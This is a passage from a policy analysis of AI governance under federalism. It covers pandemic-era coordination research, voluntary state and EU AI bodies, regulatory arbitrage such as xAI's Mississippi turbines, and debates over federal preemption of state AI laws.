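A state that counts only the effect of its own order stops at *x* = 1, because further restriction would do it more harm than good. If every state does this, each gains 3.5. If the states chose together, they would set *x* = 4 and each would gain 8, so acting alone loses more than half of the possible gain. The true loss is probably smaller, because each extra order keeps fewer additional people at home.

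Holtz and colleagues measured the effect of poor coordination on movement, using phone data that showed whether people left home and how far they went. The data did not show whether those people wore masks, met friends indoors or caught the virus, so the study did not measure the effect on deaths.

Closely connected states may also have reacted to the same news, which would look like influence. The researchers used the weather to tell the two apart. Rain in one state keeps people at home there but has no direct effect on people far away, so a matching change in a distant, connected state suggests real influence.

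The data come from early 2020, when people were unusually responsive to official orders. Texas's reopening in March 2021 had little effect on cases, and by then state orders probably had less influence across state lines too.

### Institutions, parties and circumstance

Most of these comparisons cover two to five countries, and Kleider and Toubeau object that this is too few to separate the possible causes. Germany and Italy differ in their constitutions, party politics, wealth and the date their outbreaks began, and any of these could explain why one had less conflict. Kleider and Toubeau consider six conditions at a time. Even if each condition is simply present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and two countries can test only two of them.

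Their own study has 52 observations, covering thirteen countries in each of four periods. They scored each observation on conditions such as the strength of the regions' role in national decisions and the gap between governments' positions on restrictions. They then looked for conditions that were nearly always present when governments coordinated or when they failed to. A condition that was always present would score 1, and they used 0.9 as the threshold.

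From March to December 2020, countries that coordinated instead of centralizing nearly always had institutions through which regions and the national government already shared decisions, such as an upper chamber or regular meetings. The score for this pattern was 0.904, just above the threshold. But Belgium and Spain also had such institutions and still centralized at the height of the outbreak. Schnabel and Hegele's second study likewise found that strong councils did not by themselves bring closer coordination.

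Where governments did not coordinate, the clearest common factor was that the parties in power nationally and regionally disagreed about restrictions, with a score of 0.94. The three main cases were the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Australian governments also disagreed by this measure but still coordinated; there were few of them, and they had a forum in which to bargain. Strong regional identities, such as those in Quebec and Scotland, did not explain the failures to coordinate.

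This is better evidence than a comparison of two countries, but it's still limited. The result for parties rests largely on three countries, each counted four times. The United States is also the only one of the thirteen countries with a fully presidential system, so the study cannot separate the effect of partisan conflict from the effect of the presidency that Lecours and colleagues describe.

A 2024 article by Kleider and Toubeau on thirteen advanced democracies suggests that where institutions encouraged coordination, governments used it instead of centralizing power. Where governments did not coordinate, the national government may therefore have taken over rather than leaving regions to cope alone.

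Coordination also doesn't match up with how many people died. Baum, Musolino and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, report excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, for sixteen countries. Five of them are in Kleider and Toubeau's study as well:

| Country | How its governments worked in 2020 | Excess deaths per 100,000 by December 1, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
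| Australia | Coordinated throughout | 4 |
| United States | Did not coordinate | 107 |
| United Kingdom | Did not coordinate | 112 |
| Belgium | Coordinated, centralized at the height of the outbreak, then coordinated again | 158 |
| Spain | Same as Belgium | 169 |

Australia could close its sea and air borders before the virus had spread widely, while Belgium and Spain were among the first countries in Europe to suffer large outbreaks. With differences like these, a comparison of five countries can't show how coordination affects health. The pandemic research is more useful for the narrower question of whether people could tell which government would decide and whether its decision would last.

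### Voluntary coordination on AI

American states and the EU already have several bodies for coordinating on AI, and AI companies have made an agreement with the White House, but neither the bodies nor the agreement can bind anyone the way a statute does.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's AI task force | State attorneys general, with OpenAI and Microsoft | Nothing; each attorney general can still sue |
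| Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group | Legislators from more than 45 states | Nothing; each legislature passes its own law |
| EU AI Board | One representative of each member state | Nothing; it advises the Commission and national authorities |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | AI companies and the president | Nothing by law, though breaking a public promise could count as deceiving consumers |

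Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, launched the attorneys general's task force in November 2025 to work out basic safeguards for AI developers to adopt. OpenAI took part, but nine states still sued the company within a year. The task force may help attorneys general learn from each other and from the companies, but following its advice would not protect a developer from a lawsuit.

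The legislators' group shows that states can work from a shared text and still end up with different results. Its members, led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney, discussed common definitions and similar bills on high-risk AI. Colorado passed its version in 2024 and has since replaced it. Virginia's legislature passed one in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's bill failed in both years, and Texas turned a similar draft into a much narrower law about intent. Companies could learn from the group's 2024 drafts what some legislators wanted, but very little about which rules would be in force two years later.

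States came closer to a common rule on frontier models by copying each other. Governor Hochul had New York's RAISE Act rewritten to follow California's law more closely, and Illinois then used much the same definitions. States can copy each other without meeting, but this doesn't ensure that a state will keep its law in line if another state changes the original.

In 2025 California's privacy agency and several state attorneys general agreed to share expertise and coordinate investigations. That September three of the participating states, California, Colorado and Connecticut, jointly contacted businesses that appeared to ignore consumers' requests to opt out of the sale of their data. Agreements like this can lead to enforcement because the participants already have similar laws and only need to pool their work.

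States can bind each other only through an interstate compact, a contract between states that courts can enforce. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was created by one. A compact that increased the states' power and reduced the federal government's would need the consent of Congress, which has spent much of the past two years debating how to restrict state AI laws.

The EU's AI Board has less power than the EU's data-protection board, which can overrule a national authority, as it did when it made Ireland's regulator fine Meta. The AI Board can only issue opinions and recommendations, and disputes between national authorities go to the Commission. It therefore resembles Germany's conference of state premiers (MPK), except that its members are officials, not heads of government, so they have less power to commit their countries.

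President Trump's accord coordinates companies instead of governments. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

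The accord could still bring audits before the states do, since Illinois does not require them until 2028. But it gives state attorneys general no new duty to enforce, and it cannot override state laws, for the same reason the president's executive order cannot.

Earlier promises give some idea of what to expect. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden White House, beginning in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was about half of the possible points. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but outsiders could not tell. The new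 accord is more specific, with named tasks and dates, so its failures should be easier to see.

### How far the comparison holds

In 2020 every government faced the same emergency at nearly the same time. Kleider and Toubeau found that the scale of the outbreak pushed countries toward either coordination or centralization. AI has produced serious incidents, but none that forced fifty governors to act in the same week. Without that pressure, voluntary AI bodies may not get even the few months of close cooperation that the German premiers managed. However, legislators have more time to agree than the premiers had, and states have less reason to want different rules because the effects of an AI model vary less from state to state than infections did.

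Party politics also works differently on AI than it did in the pandemic. Where governments failed to coordinate in the pandemic, disagreement between parties was the main factor. On AI, Republican and Democratic attorneys general have investigated OpenAI together, and the White House has pressed both Republican and Democratic states to drop their bills. The pandemic studies may therefore make cooperation among the states look harder than it is. They fit the conflict between the states and Washington better, because those two sides disagree about whether the states should regulate at all.

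The largest difference between the pandemic and AI is that AI has no equivalent of infection rates. Every German Land had comparable rates, which let Barbaro and colleagues show that premiers shifted blame. Without such figures for AI, residents of a state that ignores its AI law cannot tell whether they suffer more harm than people in neighboring states.

Incident reports could supply part of the missing record. From January 2027, California's emergency-services office must produce an anonymized yearly summary of critical safety incidents. The summary will contain only what companies and the public report, and it won't show whether Californians were safer than Texans.

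## Regulatory arbitrage between jurisdictions

When governments don't coordinate their rules, people can exploit the differences. A company can move a regulated activity to a place with weaker rules or enforcement, as xAI does by generating power in Mississippi for a data center in Tennessee. It can also withhold a product from a strict place and sell it everywhere else, as Apple and Meta did when they held AI features back from the European Union. Or someone can ask an organization outside the strict place to do what the local rule forbids, as San Francisco police did when they asked other forces to run facial-recognition searches that their own city had banned.

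### When moving pays

A company gains by relocating when it saves more in compliance costs than it spends on moving and loses in profit from missed sales. Whether it gains depends largely on whether the rule applies to plants in the state or to products that the state's residents use.

Suppose a company makes $500 million a year in profit from customers across the United States, and one state adopts a rule that costs $8 million a year to obey. Moving the company's plant to the next state would cost $20 million once. Over ten years, the totals are:

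| Rule applies to | Company's response | Saves | Gives up | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in the state | Moves the plant, keeps the customers | $80 million | $20 million | Gains $60 million |
| Products used by residents, 12% of customers | Moves the plant | Nothing | $20 million | Loses $20 million |
| Products used by residents, 12% of customers | Stops selling there | $80 million | $600 million | Loses $520 million |
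| Products used by residents, 0.9% of customers | Stops selling there | $80 million | $45 million | Gains $35 million |

In this example, a company is better off leaving a state's market only if the state has less than 1.6% of its customers (8/500). Mississippi has about 0.9% of the US population and California about 12%. A company may therefore withdraw its product from a small state with an expensive rule, but it will probably stay in a large one.

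AI companies can avoid some rules by building elsewhere, but not others. New York's frontier AI law covers models that operate in the state, wherever the developer trained them, while air permits and zoning rules depend on where a data center is located. Companies would probably look for lenient places to build data centers, but stay and contest the rules for their models.

### Racing to the bottom, or to the top

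States may relax their rules to attract or keep factories. Critics call this a race to the bottom, and a game between two states shows how it could happen. Suppose each state has two factories, each worth 3 units a year to the state in wages and taxes. If only one state relaxes its pollution rule, one of the other's factories moves there. Dirtier air costs a lax state 2 units. State A's result comes first in each pair:

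| | State B strict | State B lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A strict | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| State A lax | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

States A and B each do better with lax rules whatever the other does, so both relax their rules. Each gets 4, with the same number of factories as before and dirtier air. A federal floor that kept both strict would give each 6.

The law professor Richard Revesz disputed this reasoning in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). He compared states competing for factories to sellers competing for buyers, a kind of competition that normally gives people what they want. The game produces a bad result partly because it assumes that a state loses 3 units when a factory leaves. In the economic models Revesz used, many states compete and residents would find other work at similar pay, so a state gains little by accepting more pollution than its residents will tolerate.

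The game also leaves out what the factories save. If lax rules saved each of the four factories more than 1 unit, together they would save more than the 4 units the two states lose. Revesz added that a federal pollution floor would push states to compete on something else, such as taxes or workplace safety. He accepted that pollution crossing state lines was a good reason for federal rules.

His argument depends on officials weighing jobs and pollution as their residents would. The law scholar Peter Swire later cited interest groups as one reason states may provide too little environmental law. He also described the reverse of a race to the bottom, in which each place tries to keep out facilities that have to go somewhere.

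Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car standards, which other states copied and some carmakers met nationwide. It happens when a market with strict rules is too large for companies to abandon and selling one version everywhere costs less than making two. The law professor Anu Bradford made a similar argument about European rules in "The Brussels Effect" (2012).

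The California effect should be strongest for AI rules about training and testing, because a developer trains one model for all its customers. A safety framework published to satisfy California is also available to readers in Texas. But companies can easily switch off a feature in just the places that prohibit it, so users elsewhere may not benefit from the stricter laws. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexual images made with xAI's Grok models, the social network X said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in underwear in places where such images are illegal.

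### What happened at state borders

In a race to the bottom, each state would relax its enforcement when its competitors are more lenient and ignore stricter competitors. Konisky (2007) tested this in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, using annual data on state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous-waste law from 1985 to 2000. He modeled each state's enforcement as a response to that of the states it competed with for investment. States clearly did respond to one another, but not in the lopsided way the theory predicts. For his dissertation, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2007), he also surveyed state regulators and found that competition led some states to weaken enforcement and others to strengthen it.

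Konisky and Woods reached a different answer in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which covers 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. They found that states did respond in the lopsided way, and that for mining the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Their result deserves more weight on air pollution because it covers more than twice as many years as the earlier study. But counts of inspections and penalties can also fall because companies behave better, so neither study can show how much extra pollution the competition caused.

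There is stronger evidence that polluters gather near borders, where people in the next state breathe much of the smoke. Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017), in *Gone with the Wind*, used wind records from 299 weather stations to identify the border downwind of each major air polluter. They compared these plants with large producers of hazardous waste, which the wind does not carry away. The air polluters were significantly more likely to be near the downwind border, and the pattern was stronger for those with highly toxic emissions.

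Polluters' tendency to locate near downwind state borders was weaker in states with stronger environmental programs and stronger in states that used more incentives to attract industry, which suggests that state policy played a part. According to *Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017), a summary from Indiana University, the tendency was also stronger in places with many environmental groups. Companies may have chosen border sites to avoid local opposition as well as to find lenient officials.

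*Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026) found the same strategy in the siting of coal plants but not of gas plants, which pollute less. According to an earlier account of the paper, an estimated half to three quarters of coal plants' emissions left the state within 12 hours. Location can therefore shift harm onto neighbors even when both states have the same rules on paper, as Sigman found with rivers.

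Chinese provinces did something similar after the central government set them targets for cutting water pollution in 2001. *Polluting Thy Neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) compared the last county downstream in each province with other counties along the river, before and after 2001, and compared water-polluting industries with cleaner ones. These comparisons helped rule out changes that affected all industries or all counties. Polluting activity became up to 20% higher in the last counties than in otherwise similar ones, and officials there collected pollution fees less strictly.

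China's central government later began judging officials partly on water quality at provincial borders. Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, found that the targeted pollution fell there, but heavy metals, which the targets left out, did not. A higher government can reduce border pollution without taking over enforcement, but it has to measure the right pollutants there.

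Customers can cross borders as well. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses in 2020 to compare areas within the same commuting zone that had different closure orders. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only 7 of them.

Any customer who drove from a closed county to an open one is counted twice in those 7 points, as a visit lost on one side and gained on the other. If the two sides were about the same size, at most about 3.5 points of traffic could have crossed. Most people were avoiding shops because they feared infection, so they had little reason to drive to an open one.

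People can get around a state's law online with little effort. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared each state that required pornography sites to check visitors' ages with a weighted mix of other states. Searches for the largest site, which had complied, fell by 51%. Searches for a big site that had not complied rose by 48%, and searches for VPN services, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The search data don't measure how many people used the other site. AI chatbots are just as easy to switch between, so a strict state could push some of its residents toward companies that ignore its law.

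### xAI's gas turbines

xAI's turbines are the best-documented case of an AI company gaining from a state border. In 2024 the company opened a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it with gas turbines. According to the NAACP's complaint, filed by the civil-rights organization in federal court in April 2026, xAI had 16 turbines there by August 2024 and 35 by March 2025, and had applied for no air permits before installing them. The company argued that it needed none unless a turbine stayed more than a year. Local health officials, who issue air permits in Memphis, supported that argument, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*.

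In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave the company a permit for 15 permanent turbines, with nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, limited to 87 tons per year. The NAACP and a local group appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit six to one that December, the Tri-State Defender reported. By then the company said it had removed the temporary turbines, according to WREG.

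xAI was already building its next power plant across the state line. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought a site in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025, about a mile from Colossus 2, the second Memphis data center. On July 25 an xAI executive told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that the company thought it could run turbines there without permits. Four days later MDEQ agreed. The turbines were "mobile", it reasoned, because each would stay on a trailer, and they would be on site for less than twelve months.

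| | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Air regulator | Shelby County Health Department | MDEQ and the state's permit board |
| Most turbines without a permit | 35, in March 2025 | 69, in July 2026 |
| Why the regulator allowed them | On site for under a year | On trailers, and on site for under a year |
| Permit for permanent turbines | 15 turbines, 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year | 41 turbines, 423 tons a year |
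| Position in late 2026 | Permit upheld; company says the temporary turbines are gone | Federal lawsuit under way; temporary turbines due to retire by July 2027 |

The exemption let xAI generate power without waiting for permanent turbines with proper controls. The NAACP calculated that the first 27 Southaven turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year while generating 495 megawatts, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. The permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026 allows 423 tons from a 1,200-megawatt plant, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The permanent turbines would therefore emit about a tenth as much for the same capacity.

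Gaffney (2026) reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the 69 turbines had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts by July. Mississippi's one-year limit applied to each turbine, so xAI could run the plant for longer by adding new ones. MDEQ said in May that xAI did not have to notify the agency when it added more.

EPA did not accept the trailer argument in its rules. Its older standard for turbines covers any that do not propel themselves while working, even if they sit on a vehicle. A new standard, which took effect on January 15, 2026, loosened the limits on some turbines but treated temporary ones as stationary. EPA (2026) explains that a turbine in place for more than 24 months cannot count as temporary for any of that time. The new rule would exempt some portable turbines, but only after EPA has written emission standards for them, according to the law firm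 Clark Hill and to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. (Trinity had written to MDEQ on xAI's behalf about the Southaven turbines.)

EPA did not enforce its rule against xAI. The NAACP sued under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens sue a polluter when the government hasn't. It asked for pollution controls, an order to stop running turbines without permits, and penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation. In May it sought an emergency order to halt the turbines.

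In June the Justice Department asked to join the suit and have it dismissed, arguing that the executive branch has the final say over enforcing federal law. It also cited national security, because the Pentagon uses Grok. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported that EPA's administrator backed the motion in July. The agency whose rules required permits therefore supported ending one of the two lawsuits filed by then to enforce them there. Residents had filed the other in June.

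Mississippi also defended xAI. According to Our Tupelo, Governor Tate Reeves wrote that the company's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and that shutting down the turbines would seriously disrupt the state's economy. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that the six planned data centers are expected to provide 100 jobs. The two-state game describes this kind of bargain, though the state may have gained less from it than the governor expected.

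On July 30 MDEQ ordered the company to retire all 69 temporary turbines, starting on August 18. According to Rozier (2026), *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, it let 13 run past the original twelve-month deadline, three of them by up to five months, because the permanent turbines were late. The last must stop by July 14, 2027, almost two years after the first arrived. At the end of August the company said it had shut down 11.

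Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the Justice Department could join the NAACP's suit but could not dismiss it. Four days later, the department filed a new claim asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On October 30 she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), she wrote that MDEQ had given the company fair notice of its view but that the court did not have to follow that view, and that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. By early November nobody had paid a penalty, and Brown had not decided whether xAI broke the law.

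Even the maximum penalty may be small compared with the revenue the turbines support. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, 495 megawatts would be worth about $13.6 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.9% of that. If the judge counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or a quarter of the revenue. xAI may earn less than Cleanview's average, but the gap is wide enough to explain why a company might prefer to build before legal disputes are settled.

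The state border's role is harder to judge. Shelby County had accepted much the same exemption, so xAI did not find a weaker rule in Mississippi. The Southaven site was also convenient because it had previously housed a power plant. But by July 2025 xAI had a permit with a limit in Memphis and faced organized opponents who had written hundreds of letters. In Mississippi it got a new regulator, a new twelve-month exemption and a state government that wanted the investment. Memphis residents still breathe the exhaust, but their county has no authority over the plant. Under the Clean Air Act, Tennessee could petition EPA to act against pollution from another state, though EPA has so far supported xAI in court.

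### Asking the police next door

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, did the same in 2020. Douglas MacMillan reported in the *Washington Post* in May 2024 that officers in both cities had since asked other police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco officers asked at least five times but got no match. Austin officers received results of at least 13 searches from a neighboring department, and some appeared to include a match.

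Unlike moving a power plant, asking a neighboring police force to run a facial recognition search takes almost no money or effort, and that force breaks no rule of its own. San Francisco's lawmakers foresaw this, so their ordinance forbids city departments to use information obtained from facial recognition as well as the technology itself. The police department admitted that its officers had broken the law by making such requests anyway, but it faced no consequences from the city.

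Only eighteen requests are known from about five years, which suggests that the bans stopped most searches. The true number is probably higher, because officers can ask by phone or email. A state or federal rule covering every police force would make it harder to find a neighboring force willing to run a search, but it would also take the decision away from cities.

### Products that stop at the border

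Companies have withheld AI features from some American states for years, mostly to avoid privacy lawsuits. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2018, Google launched a feature that matched users' selfies with museum portraits, but did not offer it in Illinois or in Texas, which has a similar law. Sony did not sell its robot dog, aibo, in Illinois because the dog recognizes faces. In 2022, Meta turned off some face filters in both states, three months after Texas sued it.

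Illinois has nearly 4% of the US population and Texas about 9%, far above the 1.6% at which leaving a market was profitable in the earlier example. These companies stayed in both states and dropped one feature, which cost them little. Withholding an entire product is more likely in a small state. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked everyone in Mississippi after the Supreme Court declined to suspend a law that required it to check users' ages and allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

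In Europe, the usual result has been a delay:

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI did not name one |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |

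All four products eventually arrived, after delays ranging from under three months to eighteen months. None of the companies blamed the AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Translation and ordinary launch schedules may account for part of the wait, so the table shows the longest delays the law could have caused for Europeans.

Apple attributed its delay to regulatory uncertainty under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next image-processing Llama model in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The model's license then barred companies based in the EU from using it, though EU residents could use products that others had built with it.

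These statements fit the idea that doubt about a rule can drive companies away even if the rule itself would not. But both companies were pressing the EU to change its laws, and withholding a product gives customers a reason to complain to their government. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took Apple's decision as an admission that its AI features would restrict competition.

### Moves and threats to move

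There are few documented cases of AI developers relocating to escape a rule about AI, and the clearest involved Uber's self-driving cars. In December 2016 the company began testing them in San Francisco without the state's $150 testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California canceled the cars' registrations, and the next day Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed them.

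In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators listed the state's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing causes, but they mostly blamed the safety driver, who had been watching her phone, and Uber's safety practices. Uber had obtained a California permit in 2017, so getting one had not been a serious obstacle.

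Which copyright law applies to AI training also depends on where the training happens. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the photographs used to train its image generator, Getty dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Nothing suggests that Stability AI trained its model abroad for that reason, but other developers could do so to avoid similar claims. The EU tried to prevent this tactic in the AI Act. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for respecting its copyright law, and according to the act's preamble, this applies wherever the training happened.

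No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters, staff or training to escape the California, New York or Illinois acts. Such moves have mostly been threats made in lobbying. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the state's current frontier law. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever the company was based.

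Wiener was right about the law, since moving OpenAI's offices to Texas would not have freed it from the bill. People and investment might still have left, as Kwon warned, but he offered no evidence that they would. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. Kwon's letter may have helped persuade him, but its effect can't be separated from that of the many other companies and politicians who opposed the bill.

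OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar threat in May 2023, telling reporters in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still being negotiated. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". The company has since opened offices in several EU countries.

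## Whether one national rule would be more predictable than many

AI companies rarely leave a state because they dislike its rules. More often, they ask the federal government to replace all state rules with a single national one. A national rule would probably be cheaper to follow, but not necessarily easier to predict, because it can change for the whole country at once.

### The case for one standard

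President Trump made the case for a single national rule in his December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025). He objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he said makes compliance especially hard for start-ups. He also wrote that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders and that others force "ideological bias" into models. Much of the industry shares his objection to the patchwork. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has also lobbied for a national standard.

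The argument about start-ups depends on fixed costs. If learning and following one state's AI law cost every company $50,000 a year, ten different state laws would cost a firm with $2 million in revenue 25% of that revenue, while a single national law would cost it 2.5%. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay only 0.1% even with ten laws. The argument is strong for laws on hiring tools or chatbots, which apply to small firms, and weak for the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Nobody has good figures for the real costs, and Trump gave none in the order.

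A better argument for a national rule on frontier models is that a state's testing rule affects people who had no vote on it. Texans use models that California's legislature has helped to shape. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe the economic principle that the most local government able to manage a problem should handle it, provided that government bears the full effects of its choices. California does not bear the full effects of a rule on model training, so the principle supports a national rule. They add that the federal government can attract technical staff more easily than a state can, and already has expertise in weapons and other national-security risks.

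### The case for leaving room for the states

Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, accepts that strong federal policy on AI might be better than state laws. But in *Federalism, AI, and the Environment*, published on Legal Planet, he points out that Congress now finds it very hard to pass laws on major issues, and that the Supreme Court has stopped federal agencies from deciding such issues without clear permission from Congress. That leaves the states to act, which he calls "better than nothing", and he says it lets them try out solutions before the federal government settles on one.

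Rubenstein argues that Congress would first have to agree on what a national AI policy is for, and he thinks the country is nowhere near agreement. Until then, he writes, federalism keeps any single institution from having unchecked control over AI. He doesn't assume that the states will regulate well, but he sees conflict between governments as useful in itself, because it often reflects real disagreement about goals and because too little friction "can be as dangerous as too much".

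EPIC's case for the states concerns who has the legal power to displace their laws. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, disputes that uniformity brings stability. He argues that a system with several regulators is more resilient and that the federal government should cooperate with the states instead of silencing them.

Rubenstein's argument tends to understate the drawbacks of friction. Colorado, for example, spent two years arguing over an act that never took effect. But his point about Congress has held up. Members have introduced serious bills in 2026, and Senate negotiators were drafting another in September, but Congress has passed none of them. The September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

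### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

A third group would accept a national rule if Congress first decided what the rule should require. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI makes this case in *AI Federalism* (2025). He thinks the federal government would ideally lead on frontier development. His main condition is that Congress should override state law only on the subjects where it sets federal policy. If it required frontier developers to publish safety information and protected their whistleblowers, it could override state laws on those two subjects but should leave state rules on self-driving cars alone.

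Bullock also objects to overriding the states now and regulating later, because that takes away Congress's main reason to act. Companies facing fifty legislatures will bargain for a federal law, but they have little to gain from one once they are free of state rules. He concedes that his approach would let some bad state laws take effect. He also concedes that early rules can lock an industry into a poor system, which is a real argument for overriding the states early.

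Dean Ball, who helped draft the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, has proposed such a trade. Developers would face a federal transparency duty slightly stricter than the state ones. In return, Congress would override state laws in four categories for three years: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Bullock likes how specific the proposal is, though he thinks the mental health category is too broad.

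The June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act that replaced it show how much the terms of a national rule matter. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the draft because it would have barred even light state transparency rules. It endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the override of state law to the catastrophic risks that the federal duties address, according to Capitol Releases. The override and the duties still don't match exactly, because smaller developers would be exempt from both the federal duties and the overridden state rules.

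### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress treated earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified food. They found that it rarely overrode state law without putting a federal rule in its place, and rarely took over a whole subject. The laws that did override state law usually had support from both parties. They tended to pass after state rules had begun to conflict but before those rules were well established, when companies feared further state laws more than a single federal one.

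In the late 1980s many states were considering their own food labeling laws, and food manufacturers asked Congress to stop them. The George H. W. Bush administration was skeptical at first, but agreed after legislators wrote tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

Congress can also override a single state's law. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. The law took effect in July 2016, and within a month Congress overrode it and ordered a much weaker federal label. Food companies did not have to use that label until 2022, so for more than five years neither Vermont nor the federal government required one.

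One exception is the 1978 law in which Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and also removed most federal control over them. Bullock regards this as legitimate because Congress had decided that nobody should regulate fares and left the rest of state aviation law alone. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws covered a far wider area. He compares it to barring states, early in the history of electricity, from licensing electricians or deciding where power lines should run.

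In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that AI did not yet need a general federal override of state laws. States had passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024, but most were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children. Only Colorado had regulated developers broadly. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought model development was the strongest candidate for federal rules, beginning with transparency and national security.

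Events since then mostly support them. Colorado has narrowed its act, and the three frontier laws hardly differ. Companies do not yet have the conflicting duties that have usually led to a federal law. They do fear that more states will act, and in the case of food labels that fear was enough to bring about a federal law.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn companies that a national regulator may not be lenient. Critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration for slowing innovation, and a company that dislikes a single national regulator cannot avoid it by moving elsewhere in the country.

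### Two national policies that Washington reversed

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never made it final. President Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told agencies to undo the policies that followed from it.

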